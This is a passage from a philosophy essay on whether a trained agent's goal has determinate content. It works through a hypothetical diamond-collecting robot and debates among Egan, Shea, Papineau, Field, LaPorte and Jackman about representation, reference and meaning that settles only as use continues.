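The device computes "and" on one reading and "or" on the other. Connecting it to more circuitry doesn't settle which, because swapping "true" and "false" throughout the whole system still leaves a consistent reading. Facchin thinks this is a serious problem for Egan because mathematical content belongs to her theory proper and not to the gloss, so she can't attribute its indeterminacy to the theorist's purposes. He also suspects that her account is circular, since she seems to explain what a system computes by what its states represent, and what they represent by what it computes.

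The objection has some basis, because Egan had said that computational states have their mathematical content essentially. But she had also said that mathematical content has a pragmatic rationale, and that computational theorizing does not depend on finding a natural relation that fixes it. In the precis she writes that there is "little point in asking" whether a structure really represents a particular vector. This answer means she can't say that the device computes "and" rather than "or," and Orlandi wonders whether mathematical content should still be called content. But behavior can still be predicted. Two inputs of @ produce @ on either reading, and what the collector does with a moissanite depends on the symbols that go in and come out.

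Facchin's objection from adversarial examples bears more directly on prediction. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, sometimes in a single pixel, so that a neural network that classified the original correctly misclassifies the altered version with great confidence. These errors surprised the engineers who had designed the networks and knew what functions they computed. Networks with different structures and weights often misclassify the same altered image. So the errors form a pattern that doesn't match any pattern in the networks' mathematical contents.

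Facchin adds that researchers bring in everyday content to explain the errors. Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess which label a machine would give to an altered image, and their accuracy was well above chance. They suggested that networks fail to distinguish between looking like a thing and appearing to be that thing. A toy tiger, for example, looks like a tiger but doesn't appear to be one. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks rely on features that help classify ordinary images but that a small change can disrupt. Their definition of a feature is mathematical, but Facchin argues that it tacitly depends on human judgments of similarity.

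A deflationist can reply that the function did determine the errors, since anyone who ran the altered image through a copy of the network would have got the wrong label. The engineers couldn't tell where the errors were without trying particular images. This reply seems right, but it makes the deflationist's claim less reassuring. A complete description of the collector would determine its verdict on every stone, yet its designers might never think to check its verdict on moissanite. Facchin's case is good evidence that people who know a mechanism can fail to foresee what it does. It's weaker evidence that content explains the failure, since the proposals he cites give different causes and he doesn't claim that either is the best available.

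### Finding the mechanism without interpreting it

Egan combines realism about vehicles with pragmatism about content, and Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, doubt that the combination is stable. To find vehicles in a brain, experimenters look for neural activity that correlates with something they can vary, such as the onset of a cue, and provisionally treat the activity as representing that thing. Later results may lead them to revise the content, the function or the vehicle itself, for example by deciding that the timing of a cell's signals matters rather than their rate, or that the vehicle is a whole population of cells. Since attributions of content guide this search throughout, Mace and Roskies think that placing content outside the theory is only a verbal maneuver. They expect Egan's view to collapse into either pragmatism or realism about both vehicles and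 content.

In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* (2026), Egan answers that Mace and Roskies have confused content with the evidence for it. The cue is something in the world that correlates with the neural activity. The correlation is part of the theory and helps determine which contents are reasonable, but it is not a content. A provisional content may help a scientist find a vehicle without being part of what she finds. Egan adds that scientists want their theories to hold even in environments where the gloss that guided their work no longer applies.

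Her distinction answers the charge of a verbal maneuver, but it does less to show that each brain has one correct division into vehicles. The Brains Blog's *Author's Reply to Frances Egan* raises a related difficulty. The mathematics of Marr's filter is idealized because it ignores randomness and so allows infinite precision, whereas all neural tissue is noisy and has limited precision. The author concludes that realism about computational vehicles must also be given up.

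If so, Egan would have to give up a central part of her view, but the deflationist's answer about reflection would still hold. Suppose one engineer locates the collector's goal in a pattern of activity in its network, and another locates it in the sentence in its notes together with the circuits that read the sentence. If both have described the robot accurately, they will predict the same verdict on the moissanite. The worry about idealization is also weaker for a digital network, because an engineer can write out the finite arithmetic it performs. The worry returns if she replaces billions of numbers with a diagram that has a box labeled "goal."

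In the comments on Egan's precis, a reader raised a more general version of the objection. He argued that a theorist must already understand what the system is doing to know which correlations matter. Even the phrase "prey-catching mechanism" is an interpretation, he said, since someone could describe the frog's insides in terms of chemistry or heat instead. Egan agreed that theorists start with an ability they describe in terms of content, such as seeing where things are, but denied that their final explanation must also be in those terms.

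Her reply is reasonable. A mechanic may look for whatever is making an annoying noise, and what counts as annoying depends on who is listening, but the loose bolt he finds is there regardless. The objection is even weaker in the case of the collector, because the question is which stones will be in the robot's box at the end of the day, not how it recognizes diamonds, and we can describe those stones without attributing any content to the robot.

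### Outside the normal environment

The ecological component raises a different difficulty, because it describes the normal environment and the argument from reflection is about leaving that environment. Egan imagines a visual mechanism called Visua that computes depth by comparing points in the images on the retina. On Earth, its states vary with the edges of objects. On Twin Earth, where light behaves differently, the states of a physical duplicate vary with shadows, and tracking shadows happens to help creatures there see where things are. The two mechanisms compute the same functions with the same algorithms, so a theorist could keep that part of the theory for Twin Earth but would have to write a new ecological component.

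Egan imagines a publisher who wants one textbook for both planets. The author therefore writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows," a category that covers edges and shadows. Sales on Earth fall because readers need an appendix to work out how anyone sees an edge. Even "edgedow" might not fit the mechanism on a third planet. Egan concludes that a gloss serves a local audience. The story also shows that the facts that explain the mechanism's success in one place may not explain it in another.

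The robot's normal environment was the jeweler's tray, where every stone that passed the tester was a diamond. When the robot encounters a moissanite, that correlation fails. The old ecological component can still help explain why the robot makes what the jeweler would call a mistake, but it can't predict what the robot will do next. Predicting that requires new facts, such as how well moissanite conducts heat and what the robot's chemistry text contains. None of these facts concerns the referent of "diamond," so a deflationist can use them freely.

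She can collect them only if she knows where the robot is going and what it will read, and at the end of training she may not. A realist might claim an advantage here, because if "diamond" already refers to carbon in a certain lattice, and the robot is good at discovering what its words refer to, he can predict that it will eventually reject moissanite whichever books it finds. The deflationist will reply that being "good at discovering what its words refer to" describes the robot's routine. The robot that accepts whatever definition its book contains doesn't fit that description, and she would want to examine any other robot's routine before relying on the realist's prediction.

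## The realist case: content explains how a goal reaches new cases

A realist holds that the collector's goal already had its content when training ended, and that this content helps explain the robot's later verdicts. The best case for this view is an agent that corrects its own idea of its target. Suppose the collector begins with the rule that a stone is a diamond if it passes the thermal tester. Then it reads that moissanite passes too, so it adds a test for electrical conductivity, because most moissanite conducts and most diamonds don't. Later it learns that many blue diamonds do conduct, which means it has been throwing them away, so it switches to a spectrometer that identifies a crystal by how it scatters light.

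At each stage, a description of the goal based on the robot's current rule would have failed at the next revision. A realist who took the goal to be about carbon in a diamond lattice could have predicted the direction of the revisions, but not their timing or which instruments the robot would use. The three rules have little in common as procedures, but the realist thinks they belong together because each is an attempt to pick out the same thing.

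He still has to explain how the goal could be about lattices before the robot had any way to detect them.

### What training can make a goal about

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Nicholas Shea (2018) argues that content doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. He starts with what a system does reliably and asks what enables it to do so. He calls an output a "task function" if the system produces it across a range of inputs and external conditions, and if it has the right kind of history. An output has that history if natural selection favored it, the system learned to produce it through feedback, it helped an organism stay alive, or someone designed the system to produce it.

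An inner state then represents a condition if it correlates with that condition and the correlation plays an "unmediated" role in explaining how the system performs its task. Suppose the frog's task is to get food. The firing of its cells correlates with little black things, but this helps explain how the frog feeds only if we add that little black things near ponds are usually nutritious. The correlation with nutritious flying objects helps explain it without that added fact, so Shea concludes that the frog's state represents a nutritious flying object.

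Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, objects that the last step depends on what theorists prefer. She agrees that these correlations are objective, but argues that the frog exploits the correlation with small dark things just as much as the one with nutritious things. The explanation that mentions nutrition is only more transparent, and only because someone has already described the task as getting nutrients. She concludes that a preference for transparent explanations can't determine what a frog represents. Shea answers that explanatory relations are objective, and that a theory of content may take them for granted as other sciences do.

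This doesn't fully meet the objection that there are too many objective relations to choose from. A realist could add that once the task is settled, we don't get to choose which correlations need an extra link to explain it. But this reply works only if history settles the task. Natural selection favored frogs that caught flies, absorbed nutrients and had offspring, and it's hard to see why that history would single out one of these descriptions.

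The same problem arises for the collector. If the jeweler checked the ledger before giving each reward, training taught the robot to gather stones with ledger entries at least as directly as it taught it to gather diamonds. But she designed the setup to produce a robot that collects diamonds. Under Shea's definition, a task function can come from either learning or design, so the robot may have two that conflict over the glass with the forged entry. Knowing that it has both would not tell us whether it keeps the glass.

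Shea also sets aside beliefs and desires as harder cases. He opens his book with a remark by the philosopher Martin Davies, who doubts that correlation and function will explain the content of such states. A goal that a robot writes in its notes and reasons about is more like a desire than a frog's detector.

### Desires that aim at one result

The philosopher David Papineau, in *Is Representation Rife?*, argues that content is more determinate in creatures with beliefs and desires. He concedes that the frog's state is hard to interpret. Catching a fly fills the frog's stomach, which gets nutrients into its blood, which helps it have offspring, and it seems arbitrary to pick any one of these results as what the state represents. But a desire is for one specific result. If a woman wants an ice cream, getting it satisfies her desire whether or not the calories do her any good.

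The specific desire also helps determine what her beliefs are about. Papineau holds that a belief is true when the actions it prompts would satisfy the desires it combines with. If she goes to the fridge when she wants ice cream, she believes there is ice cream there, even if the belief comes from an old memory of what the fridge contained.

Evolution favored each desire for a whole chain of effects, so Papineau has to explain why only one of them counts as what the desire is for. He borrows a test from Neander, which identifies a part's function by what would show that the part is malfunctioning. If oxygen fails to reach the muscles because the lungs are diseased, nothing is wrong with the heart, so the heart's function is just to pump. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) applies the same test to thirst, which has done its job once water enters the body, even if a faulty stomach makes the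 water useless.

This method selects one link from a chain of effects. The collector raises a different problem, because the same 600 stones had a diamond lattice, passed the tester and appeared in the ledger. Neander's test shows that thirst aims at water in the body and not at survival. But it doesn't show whether thirst aims at H₂O or at any clear, drinkable liquid if the two had always occurred together.

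Papineau's picture still helps the realist, because it separates a goal from beliefs about how to achieve it. The frog has a single state that both registers the prey and triggers the snap, but the robot collector can stop believing that the thermal tester is a good guide and still keep its goal. In a clear sense, it has then corrected its idea of the target rather than adopted a new target. The separation also provides new evidence. If the robot asks for a spectrometer when every stone on its bench passes the tester, "stones that pass the tester" is a poor description of what it wants. A deflationist can count the request as evidence about the robot's dispositions, but a record of which stones it kept would not have included that evidence.

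### Cells that compute the same function

Even if a goal has determinate content, the content might explain nothing. Egan thinks that describing the mechanism and its normal surroundings is enough of an explanation. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts her standard for when content would belong in a scientific theory and argues that some content meets it. The standard requires that scientists use content to distinguish one kind of state from another, that a change in content change what the system does or how it does it, and that something other than the scientists' need to communicate determine the content.

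His example is a 2017 study by Chang and Tsao of cells in the macaque brain that respond to faces. The scientists marked landmarks by hand on images of 200 faces, and reduced the variation among the faces to 50 numbers. Half of these describe shape, such as the width of the face and the height of the eyes, and half describe appearance, such as the texture of the skin. A face is then a list x of 50 numbers. Each cell has its own list a, which records how strongly it responds to each number, and its response depends on the dot product of the two lists:

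a · x = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₅₀x₅₀

Some cells respond mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance, but all of them compute a dot product, and the scientists found both kinds in the same regions. Since neither computation nor location separates the two kinds, Heemskerk concludes that the study distinguishes them by their content. He grants that the lists of numbers differ from cell to cell, but says that no mathematical principle explains why a given cell has its particular numbers. To explain that, we have to mention the features of faces that the numbers measure. He also imagines that all faces become flat and each one starts to emit a distinctive sound. If the cells came to represent sound instead of shape, the animal would either stop recognizing faces or recognize them by a different method.

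Egan could answer that a cell's response to shape is a correlation, and that her theory already includes correlations between inner states and the environment. Heemskerk replies that content is narrower than correlation. Faces usually appear with hands, so a cell that correlates with faces also correlates with hands, but hands play no part in recognizing a face. He limits content to what earlier stages of the system can encode and later stages can decode. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but later neurons treat any rate above 50 as 50. An experimenter can read the difference from the neuron, but the brain can't use it, so it isn't part of the content.

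This limit is useful for predicting what an artificial agent will do. Engineers might find information about lattices in the collector's network even though the circuits that decide which stones to keep never use it. But a deflationist can state the same limit in causal terms, by saying which signals affect which later circuits. Heemskerk also concedes that "face" is only a gloss in this study, since the scientists never define it technically, and that content need only be determinate enough for the explanation at hand.

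His account fits the self-correcting collector badly. When the robot had only a thermal tester, it could register how fast a stone drew heat away but not the stone's lattice. By the encoding limit, its states were about heat until it acquired better instruments. If the content of its goal changed with its instruments, the robot never had a fixed target to correct its ideas about, and content can't explain the direction of its revisions.

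### Relying on a system outside its training

A realist can avoid this result by letting content depend on more than the agent's present abilities. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue that we can't learn what a program's outputs mean by studying its internal computation, because their meaning depends on external factors such as the program's causal history. On this approach, a collector that took the word "diamond" from the jeweler's language could have a goal about lattices before it owned any instrument.

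Cappelen and Dever imagine an opponent, an engineer called Alfred, who doesn't care whether the beep of a car's pedestrian detector means *pedestrian*, as long as the car changes course. They think Alfred's best option is to treat a system's outputs as evidence without asking what they mean. For example, if a network makes a light blink when it receives a photograph of a stop sign, we can rely on the light because the network is a reliable detector.

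Cappelen and Dever ask what entitles Alfred to call the network reliable. We know from training only that the network responds to some property of images, which they call S, and that most of the stop-sign photographs had S while most of the others didn't. S may be too complicated for any human to grasp. Two networks trained on the same photographs can respond to different properties and so classify new ones differently. Small changes to an image can also separate S from stop signs, as when someone sticks colored tape on the sign. If S and stop signs matched only by coincidence in training, we have no reason to expect the match to continue. A causal connection between stop signs and the light would give us a reason, but the connection we know about is between S and the light.

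They don't claim this argument is conclusive, and "coincidence" seems too strong. Stop signs cause red octagonal patterns in photographs, and S probably depends partly on such patterns, so the match in ordinary photographs has a causal explanation. That explanation may not cover a sign with tape on it. The argument does show that Alfred can't tell from the training record where the detector stops being reliable.

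Cappelen and Dever conjecture that a satisfactory theory of reliability would nearly be a theory of content. Shea's account makes this plausible. To call a detector reliable, we have to say what it detects, in which conditions, and what explains the match, and Shea explains content in much the same terms. A deflationist could accept the conjecture and conclude that theories of content were really theories of reliability.

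But a signal can have clear content and still be unreliable. Vervet monkeys look up when they hear the alarm call for an eagle. Papineau supposes that the monkeys are so cautious that clouds and airplanes set off most of these calls. The call still means *eagle*, because looking up benefits the monkeys only when an eagle is there. So even if we knew that the collector's goal was about lattices, we would not yet know how often the collector would recognize one.

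A theory of content seems more necessary when a program can revise its own aims. Cappelen and Dever describe a bank's program that first learns to identify loans likely to default and later changes its own categories to improve the bank's finances. They compare it to a human adviser who studies old loans and then makes good decisions. If he told us that he looked for loans that would improve the bank's finances, we would think he was hiding the property he really looked for, because improving the finances is his reason for looking for it. The comparison counts against saying that the program's "yes" now means *this loan will improve the bank's finances*. If the program could also change how it scores its own decisions, people would know even less about what it was looking for.

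This is a good objection to describing a learned goal by the purpose of the training. It doesn't count against a deflationist, who also wants to know which property drives the program's decisions.

### The burglar who keeps searching

The collector's revisions take time, and meanwhile it responds to whatever it encounters. The philosopher Timothy Williamson has an argument about explaining actions that take a long time. He holds that knowing is a state of mind, even though people can know only what is true. Knowing is therefore a "broad" state, one that involves the environment as well as what is inside the person.

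In his best-known example, a burglar ransacks a house all night, although the risk of being caught grows every hour. One explanation is that the burglar knew there was a diamond in the house. If he had only believed it, because someone had told him there was a diamond under the bed when it was actually in a drawer, his belief that the house contained a diamond would still have been true, but he would probably have left after looking under the bed. A burglar who knows at the start of the night that there is a diamond is therefore more likely to search for a long time than one who merely has a true belief.

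A critic may want to split the broad state into an inner part that does the explaining and a separate fact about the environment. The lecture notes *Williamson’s proof of the primeness of mental states* call a property "composite" if it can be split this way and "prime" if it can't. Suppose one collector robot trusts its chemistry text, in a shop where the text is accurate and the dealer's handbook is full of errors. Another trusts the handbook, in a shop where only the handbook is accurate. Both have good information about diamonds. If we move the first robot into the second shop, it trusts a faulty text and no longer has good information. Having good information is therefore prime, because it requires the robot's trust to match its surroundings and can't be split into one inner condition and one condition on the shop. The deflationist can accept this, since her prediction takes the robot's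 beliefs and its surroundings together as inputs.

If goals work like the burglar's knowledge, a collector with many connections to real diamonds should keep correcting itself when one test fails, whereas a collector whose only test happens to fit its training stones may not. But the burglar example doesn't show that reference explains this difference. Drayson points out in *Extended minds and prime mental conditions* that Williamson's view concerns people's attitudes to contents, not just the contents. Both versions of the burglar believe there is a diamond in the house, but only one knows it. The realist has to add that the goal gets its content from the same kinds of connection that make the agent persistent.

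Broad states may also predict action only because they correlate with something inside the agent. Suppose 100 burglars truly believe that there is a diamond in the house they enter. Sixty know it from several independent sources, and 54 of these search all night. The other 40 have only the false tip about the bed, and eight of them search all night. If we know only that a burglar's belief is true, we should give him a 62 percent chance of searching all night, rising to 90 percent if we learn that he has knowledge. Suppose ten more burglars have equally good sources, but the owner removed the diamond from the house an hour before they entered. They don't know that there is a diamond in the house, but we would still expect about nine of them to search all night. The quality of the burglars' sources predicts what they do at least as well as knowledge does.

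The realist can reply that an observer may know nothing about the burglar's sources. If she has to predict the night's events from facts that hold beforehand, "he knows there is a diamond in there" may be the best description she has. The environment will also affect how a longer search ends, since a burglar can find a diamond only in a house that contains one. These points give us good reason to use broad descriptions when we know little about an agent's internal workings, but they give a deflationist no reason to think that such descriptions describe a separate cause.

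### A referent that nobody tracks

Unlike the self-correcting collector, a stubborn one never doubts its thermal tester. Both robots took the word "diamond" from the same jeweler, so a realist who traces content to causal history should say that both have goals about lattices. But the stubborn robot keeps every moissanite it finds. The referent affects what a robot does only if the robot is disposed to track it, and once we know about that disposition, the referent may seem to add nothing to our prediction.

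A realist can accept the point about the stubborn robot, since nobody thinks that content produces behavior without a suitable mechanism. But he can argue that it's hard to describe a disposition to track something without mentioning that thing. The self-correcting collector would change its rule in response to a spectrometer, an X-ray image, a letter from an expert or an instrument not yet invented. A list of these responses would not explain what they have in common. Shea similarly argues that explaining an organism's behavior by listing separate inputs and movements will miss patterns that involve distant objects.

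Egan agrees that an adequate explanation must mention the distant objects, but she thinks it can do so without saying that anything represents them. For example, we can say that the collector's verdicts come to match the presence of carbon lattices as its evidence improves. Shea replies that Egan has conceded everything he needs and that they now disagree only about the word "representation." In his view, the facts she accepts are the ones that let correct representation explain success and misrepresentation explain failure. Egan denies that the dispute is merely verbal, because she thinks those facts explain success and failure without appeal to content.

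Egan's description seems to be enough to predict what the collector robot will do, since she and Shea would make the same forecast from the same facts. The realist can still say that the robot was wrong about moissanite all along and later corrected itself. On Egan's view, that is true only relative to a gloss.

The realist's forecast is also less secure for a lab-grown diamond. Each of the robot's revisions so far fixed a confusion between diamond and some other material, but a lab-grown diamond has the same lattice as a mined one. A well-equipped laboratory can often tell the two apart by traces of how they grew, but the robot can't learn from measuring a stone whether its origin matters to the goal. All 600 diamonds in its training were mined, and the jeweler may never have considered whether she wanted any other kind.

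## The indeterminist case: reflection decides what the goal covers

An indeterminist can say that no verdict on the lab-grown diamond is correct until the robot reaches one. Nothing in its training, its circuits or the jeweler's intentions settles whether the goal covers lab-grown stones. When the robot thinks the question over, it extends the goal rather than discovering what the goal already covered, and it could have extended it differently without making a mistake.

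If that is right, the gap in the goal affects what the robot does. Because of it, which stones end up in the box can depend on things that have no bearing on correctness, such as which stone arrives first. The best support for this view comes from the history of human words, because people have sometimes learned that a familiar word could have meant either of two things.

### Words that turned out to fit two things

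For Isaac Newton, an object's mass was a single quantity. Einstein's theory of relativity has two quantities in its place. An object's proper mass, m₀, is the same however fast the object moves past the person measuring it. Its relativistic mass, m, grows with its speed v, where c is the speed of light:

m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

At 60 percent of the speed of light the square root is 0.8, so an object with a proper mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. At 30 kilometers a second, roughly the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, the two masses differ by about five parts in a billion, which Newton had no way to measure.

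Hartry Field used this case in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that the word "mass," as Newtonians used it, "partially" referred to both quantities and determinately to neither. Newtonians believed that an object's mass doesn't depend on its motion, which is true only of proper mass. They also believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. On Field's approach, a sentence is true if it is true on both readings and false if it is false on both. Otherwise it is neither, so the Newtonian claim that momentum is mass times velocity is neither true nor false.

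Field's later paper *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* has an older example. Before Newton, physics did not distinguish an object's mass from its weight, and people compared objects almost entirely at the Earth's surface, where an object with more mass also weighs more. Suppose we could ask a medieval merchant whether a 10-kilogram stone on the Moon is heavier than a 5-kilogram stone on Earth. The stone on the Moon has twice the mass, but lunar gravity is about a sixth of the Earth's, so it weighs only a third as much. Even if we taught the merchant all the physics, he would still have to decide what he had meant by "heavier."

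Joseph LaPorte thinks biologists and chemists often face decisions like the merchant's. Many philosophers believe that we name a natural kind by pointing to samples, and that scientists later discover what the kind essentially is. In *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, LaPorte accepts that samples help fix what a word refers to and that a description can narrow the options. When a paleontologist points to a fossil and says that *Tyrannosaurus rex* is the *species* it belongs to, the name can't refer to dinosaurs in general. But researchers often find that the same samples belong to several plausible kinds, and they then refine the word in light of facts that the person who coined it could not have anticipated. On LaPorte's view, biologists made it true by stipulation that whales aren't fish, rather than discovering it.

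LaPorte's most striking example is jade. Levy describes it in a review of LaPorte's book, also titled *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*. For thousands of years, Chinese craftsmen worked with a single mineral, nephrite, and used their word for jade only for that. Then they encountered jadeite, which has very similar properties but a different microstructure. They knew nephrite so well that they immediately recognized jadeite as a different mineral. After a period of debate and uncertainty, they called it jade anyway, though LaPorte thinks refusing would have been just as correct.

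Gem names show that a shared structure doesn't determine the answer either. People first used "topaz" only for a yellow stone and later extended it to blue stones with basically the same structure. But they kept "ruby" for red stones, even though stones of other colors had the same structure. Similarly, the robot can learn that a lab-grown diamond has the same lattice as a natural one and still not know whether to extend "diamond" to it, as people did with "topaz," or to exclude it, as they did with "ruby."

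Levy doubts that the jade example proves as much as LaPorte wants. Chinese speakers at least sometimes distinguish the two minerals, so they may call both "jade" only in the loose way that we sometimes call koalas "bears." The same doubt could arise about the robot, which might write "diamond" beside a stone in its notes but not keep the stone. To find out how it has extended its goal, we should look at which stones it keeps rather than what it calls them.

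LaPorte thinks such decisions have limits. Biologists could have decided that whales were fish, but not that they were rodents. Likewise, an indeterminist can hold that the robot is free to decide whether its goal covers lab-grown diamonds, but that if it starts collecting window glass, it has made a mistake or acquired a different goal.

### Later usage and earlier meaning

Henry Jackman draws a different conclusion from cases like these. He defends temporal externalism, the view that how people later use a word helps determine what it meant earlier. In *We Live Forwards But Understand Backwards*, Jackman (1999) adapts an example from the philosopher Mark Wilson. Edwin lives on an isolated island where all the birds fly and nothing else does. He calls the birds "aves" and believes that all aves are alive and that only aves can fly.

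If Edwin first sees an airplane in the sky, he calls it an ave. When one lands and he finds that it isn't alive, he gives up the belief that all aves are living things, and concludes that he always meant *flying thing*. If he first sees an airplane on the ground, he says it isn't an ave. When it takes off, he gives up the belief that only aves can fly, and concludes that he always meant *bird*. Either way, he doesn't think he has changed the meaning of his word.

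Jackman thinks naturalists did something similar. Around 1820 they named a zebra from Kenya "Grant's zebra," and a few years later they named a different-looking one from what is now Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra." They later discovered that the two interbreed near the Zambezi River and shade into each other. If they had explored the Zambezi before they reached Zimbabwe, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species. "Grant's zebra has striped feet" is true as we use the name, but it would have been false if the naturalists had taken the other route, because the zebras in Zimbabwe don't have striped feet.

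Field would say that Edwin's word referred partially to birds and partially to flying things until he saw an airplane. Jackman says instead that its meaning was "unsettled." If Edwin goes on to use it for birds, it meant *bird* all along, though nobody could have known that at the time. The meaning is indeterminate only if nothing ever settles it, for instance because the islanders die out before they see an airplane or split into two communities that use the word differently. Jackman suggests that Newton's "mass" may be a case of such a split.

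A later use counts only if it preserves enough of the speakers' firmly held beliefs and no rival use preserves significantly more. English speakers once used "girl" for children of either sex, and Jackman doesn't think our narrower use shows they were wrong to call boys girls. In *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, he also limits his view to changes people make for epistemic rather than pragmatic reasons. If the robot excluded lab-grown diamonds because its box was nearly full, that presumably wouldn't show what "diamond" had meant.

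Temporal externalism seems to offer the realist a determinate goal, but the goal's content depends on the robot's later verdict and so explains that verdict poorly. On this view, if the robot eventually rejects lab-grown diamonds for a good reason, its goal was always about mined ones. Jackman suggests that we can explain why Edwin calls airplanes "aves" by saying that he means *flying thing*. But on Jackman's account, Edwin means *flying thing* partly because he goes on to call airplanes "aves."

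Jackman replies that anyone who thinks meaning depends on a community or on history already faces the problem of explaining behavior, and that whatever solves it for them will solve it for him. This is only partly convincing, because a community's past usage can shape how a speaker talks now, but its future usage can't. *Meaning in time* similarly argues that a word's meaning depends on its history but that future use can't change it retroactively.

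Field and Jackman would describe what Edwin does in the same way. They disagree only about what his word meant before he saw an airplane. The indeterminist case relies only on the fact that, on either view, whether airplanes count as aves depends on where Edwin happens to see his first one.

### Reading a purpose into one's own past

Unlike Edwin, who applies a word to things he meets, the robot has to decide what to pursue. In *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt, 2022) proposes that people get many of their goals by interpreting what they have already done.

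Under Benson-Tilsen's FIAT hypothesis (short for "Fictitious Imputed Adopted Telos", where a telos is an end or purpose), we start with reflexes, aversions and interests that push our behavior in certain directions before we have any goal in mind. We then ask, usually without noticing, what a coherent agent who behaved as we have would be trying to do. We adopt the answer as a goal and pursue it more effectively than our reflexes did. The next time we interpret our behavior, it includes what we did in pursuit of that goal, so new goals build on old ones. We also read purposes into the behavior of parents and leaders and adopt those. The purpose is fictitious because no coherent agent was pursuing it when the behavior occurred.

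One of his examples is the fear of snakes and spiders. Infants take a special interest in these animals but aren't clearly afraid of them, whereas many adults are. Perhaps a child notices that snakes hold her attention, infers that they must be important to her, and guesses that this is because they are dangerous. But as Benson-Tilsen points out, the child could equally have inferred that snakes are good to eat. Infants also take a special interest in human faces, and the hypothesis doesn't explain why they wouldn't come to see faces as threats too.

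Another example is the foot-in-the-door effect. People who have been asked to display a small sign for a cause are much more likely to agree later to put a big, ugly one in their front yard. On the FIAT account, a person who has taken a small step for the cause concludes that the cause matters to her. But here too Benson-Tilsen mentions awkward evidence that people who have done something for a purpose sometimes treat it as a license to act against that purpose.

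He doubts that the hypothesis is easy to test. It differs from the idea that people only pretend to have goals to impress others, since someone who has really adopted a goal should still act on it when nobody is watching. Other explanations are harder to distinguish from it. People who keep investing in a failing project may be adopting a goal that makes sense of their past investments, or they may just have a bias toward sticking with plans. He thinks both descriptions could be true.

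He also admits that he hasn't said how the process chooses among the many purposes that could fit the same behavior. As a colleague told him, "interpretation needs a criterion." A comment on the essay suggests judging a candidate principle like a scientific hypothesis, which gains support by making sense of what we already believe. For instance, the principle that we shouldn't treat others in ways we wouldn't like gains support by explaining why it is wrong to lie and steal.

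This doesn't help the diamond collector much, since its 600 diamonds fit the lattice, tester and ledger goals equally well. It could choose the simplest goal, but which goal is simplest depends on the collector's vocabulary. "Stones in the ledger" is a short description for a robot that reads ledgers and knows no chemistry.

These examples don't show that people generally acquire goals in the way the hypothesis describes. The indeterminist can still use the hypothesis, because an engineer could build a robot that acquires goals this way even if people don't.

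### Three hybrid stones

If nothing about the goal favors one extension over another, the result should vary with whatever else affects the agent's reasoning. The order of the cases could matter, as it does for Edwin, and so could the framing of the question. A robot that asks "Is this stone diamond?" may consult its chemistry text and keep a lab-grown stone, but if it asks "Is this the kind of stone I collect?" it may consult its own record, find only mined stones, and reject it. The criterion should matter too, since a robot that prefers the shortest rule may choose differently from one that prefers the rule closest to the jeweler's wishes.

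An invented example shows how much the order can matter. Suppose the jeweler has shown the robot a diamond grown entirely in a laboratory and told it to reject the stone. The robot then encounters three hybrids, mined diamonds with laboratory-grown layers that make up 40, 60 and 75 percent of their weight. The robot gives each new stone the same verdict as the already judged stone closest to it in percentage of laboratory growth. It starts with its mined diamonds at 0 percent, which it kept, and the laboratory diamond at 100 percent, which it rejected.

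| Order | Stone | Nearest stone already judged | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rising | 40% | 0%, kept | Keep |
| Rising | 60% | 40%, kept | Keep |
| Rising | 75% | 60%, kept | Keep |
| Falling | 75% | 100%, rejected | Reject |
| Falling | 60% | 75%, rejected | Reject |
| Falling | 40% | 60%, rejected | Reject |

The robot keeps all three stones if it meets them in rising order and rejects all three if it meets them in falling order. The order also affects later stones. After the rising order, the robot will keep its next stone if less than 87.5 percent of it is laboratory growth, since that is halfway between 75 and 100. After the falling order, the limit is 20 percent. In three of the four remaining orders, the robot also rejects every stone. In the fourth, which is 40, 75, 60, it keeps only the first.

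Suppose the robot then does what Benson-Tilsen describes and asks what purpose would make sense of its verdicts. It might write "collect stones that began as mined diamonds" after the rising order, and "collect diamonds as they came out of the ground" after the falling order. Both sentences fit its original training perfectly, and from then on the robot will plan around whichever one it wrote.

A different measure of similarity would change the result again. Suppose the 40 percent stone spent 30 days in the growing machine and the fully lab-grown stone, which the robot rejected, spent 40 days. Measured in days, the 40 percent stone is closer to the rejected stone, so the robot rejects it even if it comes first.

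### Decision or error

A realist can accept every number in this calculation and say that the goal determinately covered stones that are at least half mined, but that the robot used an unreliable shortcut to find them. On this reading, the robot made two mistakes in the rising order, when it kept the 60 and 75 percent stones, and one in the falling order, when it rejected the 40 percent stone. An agent that makes errors in pursuing a determinate goal can therefore produce the same order effects as an agent whose goal is indeterminate.

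The history of "gold" raises the same difficulty. Jackman (2020), in *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, points out that platinum passed the standard tests for gold before modern chemistry. Platinum was rare among the samples people called gold, so once chemists could tell the two apart, people concluded that earlier speakers had mistaken platinum for gold. But if large South African deposits of platinum had entered circulation earlier, people might have regarded platinum as one of two types of gold. Earlier speakers could have called the same lump "gold" in both histories, and we would say they were wrong in one and right in the other.

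To look for a difference, we could introduce the robot that encountered the stones in rising order to the one that encountered them in falling order. If their shared goal has a determinate boundary, and they are good at finding it, they should take their disagreement as a sign of error and move toward the same answer. Suppose they judge the three stones again, comparing each only with the original stones at 0 and 100 percent. Both now keep the 40 percent stone and reject the others.

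This agreement does not show that the boundary was at 50 percent all along, as a realist might claim, because it comes from the way the robots measured similarity. If they had counted days in the machine, they could have agreed on a different boundary. Continued disagreement would not prove that there was no boundary either, since both robots might be stubborn. Order effects are therefore weak evidence of indeterminacy, in a robot or in a language model. Cases like the merchant's are stronger evidence, because someone could know all the relevant physics and still find nothing that makes one answer correct.

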